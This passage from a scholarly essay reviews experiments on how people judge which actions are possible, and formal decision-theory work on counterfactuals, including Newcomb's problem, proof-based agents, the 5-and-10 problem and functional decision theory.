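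Nahmias and Dylan Murray later found support for another part of Yudkowsky's diagnosis. People who said that determinism takes away freedom also tended to say that, in a deterministic world, a person's beliefs and decisions make no difference to what they do. This misunderstanding of determinism is very similar to the one Yudkowsky described when he wrote that people picture themselves and physics as rival causes. But David Rose and Shaun Nichols argued in *The Lesson of Bypassing* (2013) that people first judge that determinism is incompatible with freedom, and that this judgment leads them to deny that decisions have any effect. If they are right, clearing up the misunderstanding might not change many people's minds about freedom.

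People may also fail to imagine determinism at all. Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues (2020) re-examined two well-known studies in which participants had seemed to regard freedom and determinism as compatible. They found that many participants had assumed that the people in the studies' scenarios could still depart from what was determined. This makes it hard to conclude much from participants' answers, whether or not they favor compatibility.

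### Which actions seem possible

Jonathan Phillips and Fiery Cushman (2017) studied something closer to Yudkowsky's label. In *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible*, they described situations to participants and asked whether certain events were possible. Some events were ordinary, and others were immoral, irrational, improbable or contrary to the laws of nature. One group had to answer within 1.5 seconds, while another had to wait at least that long. The group that answered quickly was more likely than the group that waited to call immoral and irrational actions impossible, even though those actions were physically possible.

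This is awkward for the simplest version of Yudkowsky's account. A forward-chaining program labels theft by the same rule as an honest purchase and uses preferences only afterwards. If human planning worked like that, people under time pressure should have no special trouble seeing that someone could steal. Values seem to affect which actions people first treat as possible, and people seem to add others when they have time to reflect. However, the participants were judging other people's situations, not making their own decisions. Some of those in a hurry may also have answered a different question, such as whether the action was acceptable.

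Research on how options come to mind suggests something similar. Adam Morris, Phillips, Cushman and a colleague reported nine experiments with 3,972 people in *Generating Options and Choosing Between Them Depend on Distinct Forms of Value Representation* (2021). They found that people tend to think first of actions that have been valuable in the past, even when that past value is irrelevant to the current problem. People then compare this small set of actions more carefully, using what matters in the present case. This second stage resembles the comparison Yudkowsky described. The first stage partly answers the reader who asked where the options come from, and it supports Aaronson's suspicion that an efficient mind never considers most of what it could do.

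Children can plan long before they can discuss free will, so they provide another test. Tamar Kushnir and colleagues (2015) asked four-year-olds and six-year-olds whether people could choose to act against their own desires, for instance by not eating something tasty. The older children were more likely to say yes. A planner that labelled actions before consulting its preferences would have no difficulty with the question at any age. Perhaps four-year-olds have the label but haven't yet learned to use "could" for it. Or perhaps people have to learn the separation between what one can do and what one wants to do, which Yudkowsky took to be built into planning.

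None of these experiments manipulated a person's search for a plan and measured whether the feeling of "I could" changed with it. The discussion group's unsolved case suggests one way to compare the rival algorithms: researchers could ask people who have just spent some money whether they could have burned it instead. On Yudkowsky's account, they should readily say yes, because they know how to burn banknotes. On the group's account, they should hesitate, because they know themselves well enough to be almost certain they would never have done it.

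## "Could" in decision theory, 2009 to 2026

Experiments can show which actions people think of when they plan, but not what a good decision-maker *ought* to work out when it supposes that it takes an action it will in fact reject. Yudkowsky's 2008 algorithm had a line for each possible output, but he only hinted at how to fill those lines in. From 2009, several of his readers and colleagues tried to specify exactly how to do so.

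Anna Salamon raised the question on LessWrong that year. She defined a could/would/should agent as one that lists actions it "could" take, estimates what it "would" gain from each, and then takes the action with the highest estimate. Humans and chess programs work roughly like this, while rivers and thermostats have their effects without considering alternatives. A deterministic agent will take only one action, so its other estimates describe what would happen if something impossible happened. Salamon asked why calculating such things should help. The success of these agents would be no surprise if several futures were really open, since they would pick the best one. Arbitrary estimates would not help, because an agent with made-up options and payoffs would choose badly.

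She looked for an answer in the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who gave exact rules for the "surgery" on causal models that Yudkowsky had relied on. To find out how busy the beach would have been if last Wednesday had been sunny, we set "sunny" to yes, whatever the season, and recalculate the number of visitors. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) points out that Pearl restricts this method to deterministic systems, partly because he thinks nobody can define counterfactuals without determinism. This reverses the old worry about determinism, because if fixed rules connect the parts of a system, changing one part has a definite result.

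The method doesn't specify which part to change. McCarthy and Hayes had faced the same difficulty in deciding whether to separate a person from the world at the joints, the nerves or the will. Salamon considered changing the agent's physical action, the circuitry that produces it, or the abstract calculation the circuitry carries out. The choice makes little difference in ordinary cases, but it matters a great deal in a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

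### Newcomb's problem

A transparent box contains $1,000, and an opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A very reliable predictor has already studied you, and she put the million in the opaque box only if she predicted that you would take that box alone.

If we change only your physical action, the contents of the boxes stay the same, so taking both always gets you $1,000 more. Causal decision theory, which evaluates actions by what they cause, therefore recommends taking both. If we instead change the result of the calculation that leads to your action, the prediction changes too, because the predictor made it by modelling that calculation. Then taking one box gets you $1,000,000 and taking both gets you $1,000.

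Philosophers disagree about which choice is rational in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and the writers who built on his work favoured taking one box, so they needed a way to suppose that both the choice and the prediction were different.

### Slepnev's program

Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer, offered one in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010). He wrote Newcomb's problem as a short program, world(), that runs another program, agent(). It uses agent()'s output once to fill the opaque box and again as the actual choice. If agent() returns 1, meaning one box, world() returns 1,000,000. If agent() returns 2, meaning both boxes, world() returns 1,000. Nothing is random, and agent() has access to the code of both programs, including its own. It then does the following:

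1. Search all formal proofs up to a fixed length for statements of the form "agent()==A implies world()==U".
2. Find the statement with the highest U.
3. Return the A in that statement.

In Newcomb's problem, the search finds "agent()==1 implies world()==1000000" and "agent()==2 implies world()==1000". Both follow from the code of world() alone, so the agent can prove them without examining itself. The agent returns 1 and gets the million.

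These two theorems correspond to the lines in Yudkowsky's algorithm that specify what would follow from each output. In the comments, Slepnev agreed that his post "can be seen as a formalization" of Yudkowsky's solution to free will, though he preferred not to discuss free will there.

Even with its own source code, the agent never proves that the supposition "I return 2" is false, as long as its proof system is consistent and the length limit leaves room for the following steps. In logic, an "if" statement with a false first half is true, as Knecht had pointed out in 2008. If the agent proved that it would not return 2, it could therefore also prove that returning 2 yields ten million, or any other amount. Ten million would be the highest U on its list, so it would return 2, and its first proof would have been wrong.

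We have just worked out that the agent returns 1, but the agent can't use the same argument. As one reader pointed out, the argument assumes that the agent's proof system is consistent, and Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. Yudkowsky had said that a mind must go through a stage of not knowing what it will decide. Slepnev's agent can't skip that stage by reasoning as we did, even with unlimited computing time and a complete description of itself.

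Another reader asked what the proof search adds to replacing agent() with 1, then with 2, and comparing the results. Slepnev conceded that it adds little here. It helps if the predictor runs a differently written program that provably gives the same answers as the agent, since the agent can discover the equivalence itself. But he called the method completely impractical and warned that it works only for an agent's suppositions about its own actions.

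In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) gave an example of how the method fails when applied to other programs. A program can output High, Med or Low, for payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, but its code makes it always output Low. Someone asking what it should have done can prove that it doesn't output Med, and therefore that "if it outputs Med, the payoff is 3". So the method may recommend Med, although High is better. Soares and Fallenstein wondered whether it makes sense to ask what such a program could have chosen: "Is a rock with the word 'Low' written on it an agent?" On Yudkowsky's account, the rock has no options because it doesn't search for any.

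### The five dollars and the ten

An agent can also choose badly because of what it proves about its own actions. Suppose it can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill and wants as much money as possible. It proves "if I take the 5, I get 5" and "if I take the 10, I get 0", so it takes the 5. The statement about the 10 is true because the agent doesn't take the 10. The agent has made no logical error, yet it has chosen the smaller bill. Decision theorists call a proof like this *spurious*.

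It is hard to believe that an agent would ever find such a proof. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe one that will. It spends a long time looking for a proof that the 5 leads to some payoff and the 10 to a lower one. If it finds one, it takes the 5, and otherwise it takes the 10. Let P be the statement "if I take the 5, I get 5, and if I take the 10, I get 0". The agent can reason as follows:

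1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. Then I will find the proof, given enough time, and take the 5.
3. I will get 5, and I won't take the 10, so both parts of P will be true.
4. So if P is provable, P is true.

The rest of the argument follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P. So a system can prove that its own proofs of a statement can be trusted only if it can prove the statement anyway. Since the agent can establish step 4, it can prove P, and it takes the 5. More time to think doesn't help, because the agent needs a long search to find the spurious proof.

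Slepnev's original agent avoids this trap if its length limit is long enough. After finding "if I take the 10, I get 0", it goes on to find "if I take the 10, I get 10". Together these imply that it won't take the 10, so for any payoff, it can prove that taking the 10 leads to that payoff. It then takes the 10 because of the highest payoff it finds this way. But the problem doesn't specify the limit, and an agent that stops at the first statement it finds for each action may stop at a spurious one.

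An agent could find a spurious proof by accident. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, writing as cousin_it, 2012) describes a world program that does a long calculation before it pays out the 10. A non-spurious proof has to follow the calculation to the end, but a spurious one can skip it because the agent is not going to take the 10. The spurious proof may therefore be shorter, and the agent may find it first.

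In *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, Fallenstein (2013) traced the problem to comparing actions. An agent that accepts any action that provably brings at least $7 is safe, because it takes the action it proved the statement about, so the statement can't be true merely because the agent does something else. But an agent that wants the *best* action, or even one better than some fallback, has to evaluate an action that it will reject.

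### Playing chicken with the universe

Slepnev published a repair, based on an idea of Vladimir Nesov's, in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). UDT, or updateless decision theory, is Wei Dai's proposal that an agent should choose by working out what follows if its algorithm behaves in a given way. Under Nesov's rule, the agent first checks whether it can prove that it won't take a particular action. If it can, it takes that action immediately.

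If the agent could prove that it won't take an action, the rule would make that conclusion false, so a system that proves only true statements contains no such proof. This also rules out the spurious proofs. If the agent could prove both "if I take the 10, I get 0" and "if I take the 10, I get 10", it could prove that it won't take the 10, which the rule has excluded. Slepnev gave his agent an imaginary oracle that reports whether a statement has a proof of any length, so the agent no longer needs an arbitrary limit on proof length. He wrote that this leaves determinism "just out of the formal system's reach".

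*UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen 2014) showed that only something like this rule guarantees the best action for one simple class of agents. But Benson-Tilsen did not find the rule satisfactory, because the agent seems to be sabotaging its own self-knowledge. The agent might delete the rule if it could edit its code, and the rule does not extend easily to agents that reason with probabilities. The rule is also not much like human deliberation. A woman who is certain that she won't burn her house down can work out what would happen if she did, without a rule that would make her burn it down if she were certain she wouldn't.

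### Are counterfactuals just in the mind?

Demski and Garrabrant see the problem as part of a larger one about agents that belong to the world they reason about. They contrast Alexei, who is playing a video game and can treat it as a function from button presses to pictures, with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to influence. Emmy's choice is one more fact about that world, and she isn't given a function from her choices to their results.

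Probabilities don't provide one. The probability of a result given an action is the probability of both divided by the probability of the action. If Emmy is certain that she won't take the 10, she has to divide zero by zero. If she has a little doubt, she can do the division, but the answer may still not be sensible. Suppose an agent nearly always turns left and would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects turning right to be a disaster because its circuits would be damaged, so it keeps turning left.

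We could instead force the agent to occasionally try each action at random, so that it learns the results from experience. This often works, but a random act can have different results from a deliberate one. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard, with an interviewer who can read its source code. The interviewer might overlook a rare, random theft but would not hire a guard that steals routinely.

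Demski and Garrabrant suggest that people can easily judge these cases from outside because whoever writes down such a problem has already separated the agent from the rest of the world, and can try out different agents in its place. Perhaps there are no correct counterfactuals and agents just make them up, which is close to Yudkowsky's conclusion that possibility is in the mind. But Demski and Garrabrant argue that calling counterfactuals subjective "doesn't dissolve the mystery", because intelligent agents in the real world do *something* to make decisions, and they do it well. A person asked about taking the 5 may have the absurd thought "I'd have to be blind" and still take the 10, while a formal agent with equally absurd expectations about the 10 can be stuck with the 5.

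They seem to be right. The traveller's planner had a table of where each action leads, so Yudkowsky could explain her sense of "could" without asking how to construct the table. Emmy has to construct her own table, and knowing that it will be in her head doesn't help her.

### If a function had a different output

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, returned to the idea of changing the abstract calculation. In their theory, an agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and asks which output would have the best results. When it imagines a different output, it also imagines the resulting changes in everything else that depends on that function. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both give 7336 for 6288 + 1048 because they compute the same function, and a good predictor's model of an agent will match the agent for the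 same reason. A functional decision theorist therefore takes only one box in Newcomb's problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the scenarios an agent imagines to notes on scratch paper, rather than treating them as worlds that exist independently of anyone's mind. This fits the 2008 posts well, but the notes now have to describe a fixed function giving a different output for the same input. No difference in the past could have made that happen, so the scenario is more like Knecht's 1 equalling 2 than like a man jumping off a cliff. Philosophers call an "if" statement whose "if" clause could not be true a *counterpossible*. One common way to evaluate ordinary counterfactuals is to look at the most similar possible world in which the "if" clause is true, but for a counterpossible there is no such world.

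Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles the "main drawback" of their theory. For now, they assume that the agent starts with a diagram of what depends on its function's output, and they say working out such a diagram from evidence may be the theory's largest open problem. They expect the difficulty to be technical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unsettled conjecture were false. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because mathematicians reason this way before they know the answer, while Emmy may already know that she will take the 5 and still need to work out what would happen if she took the 10.

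In *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, a paper for the 24th Amsterdam Colloquium, the philosopher Alexander Kocurek argues that most agents don't need counterpossibles. "The winner might have been Swedish" can mean that the runner who won might have had another nationality, or that a Swedish runner might have won. Similarly, "my decision algorithm might have recommended one box" can mean that this very function might have had a different output, which is impossible, or that I might have had a different function in my head, which is possible. Kocurek thinks the second reading is enough to support functional decision theory's recommendation in Newcomb's problem. It also suits human beings, who don't know exactly which function describes them.

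Yudkowsky and Soares had rejected a similar suggestion. They argued that the predictor modelled the function the agent actually has, so the agent would still have to imagine that model giving answers the function doesn't give. Kocurek can reply that if the agent had had a different function, the predictor would have studied that one instead. This reply works if the predictor examined the agent, but it works less well for a duplicate on the far side of the universe that happens to run the same function. Changing the agent's function wouldn't change the duplicate's, and Yudkowsky and Soares want the two to vary together even in that case.

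Kocurek also accepts that some agents are certain which function they are running. A person might become certain after years of therapy or a series of brain scans, and a program might by reading its own code. Programs like that were the reason for developing functional decision theory. Agents with this certainty do need counterpossibles, and Kocurek suggests that they could handle them by reinterpreting words. To suppose something impossible, an agent would look for other meanings of its terms that make the supposition true, and check whether the consequence is also true under those meanings. But there are a vast number of reinterpretations, and Kocurek grants that context determines which are reasonable, so this does not entirely solve the problem.

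Recent work on related questions has the same limits. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) defines the result of an action using the same kind of surgery as Pearl. If the surgery sets the action to the value it would have had anyway, nothing else changes. This rule is clear for interventions from outside, but it is about causes. An agent that has its own code needs to know which other calculations would change along with its output.

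*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes an AI system that would answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. Its users could ask how likely an event would be if the system's answer had no influence on the world, for instance because someone deleted it at once. This supposition can be false, but it must be consistent with the data the system learned from. Otherwise, calculating the conditional probability means dividing zero by zero, so the probability is undefined and any answer could appear valid.
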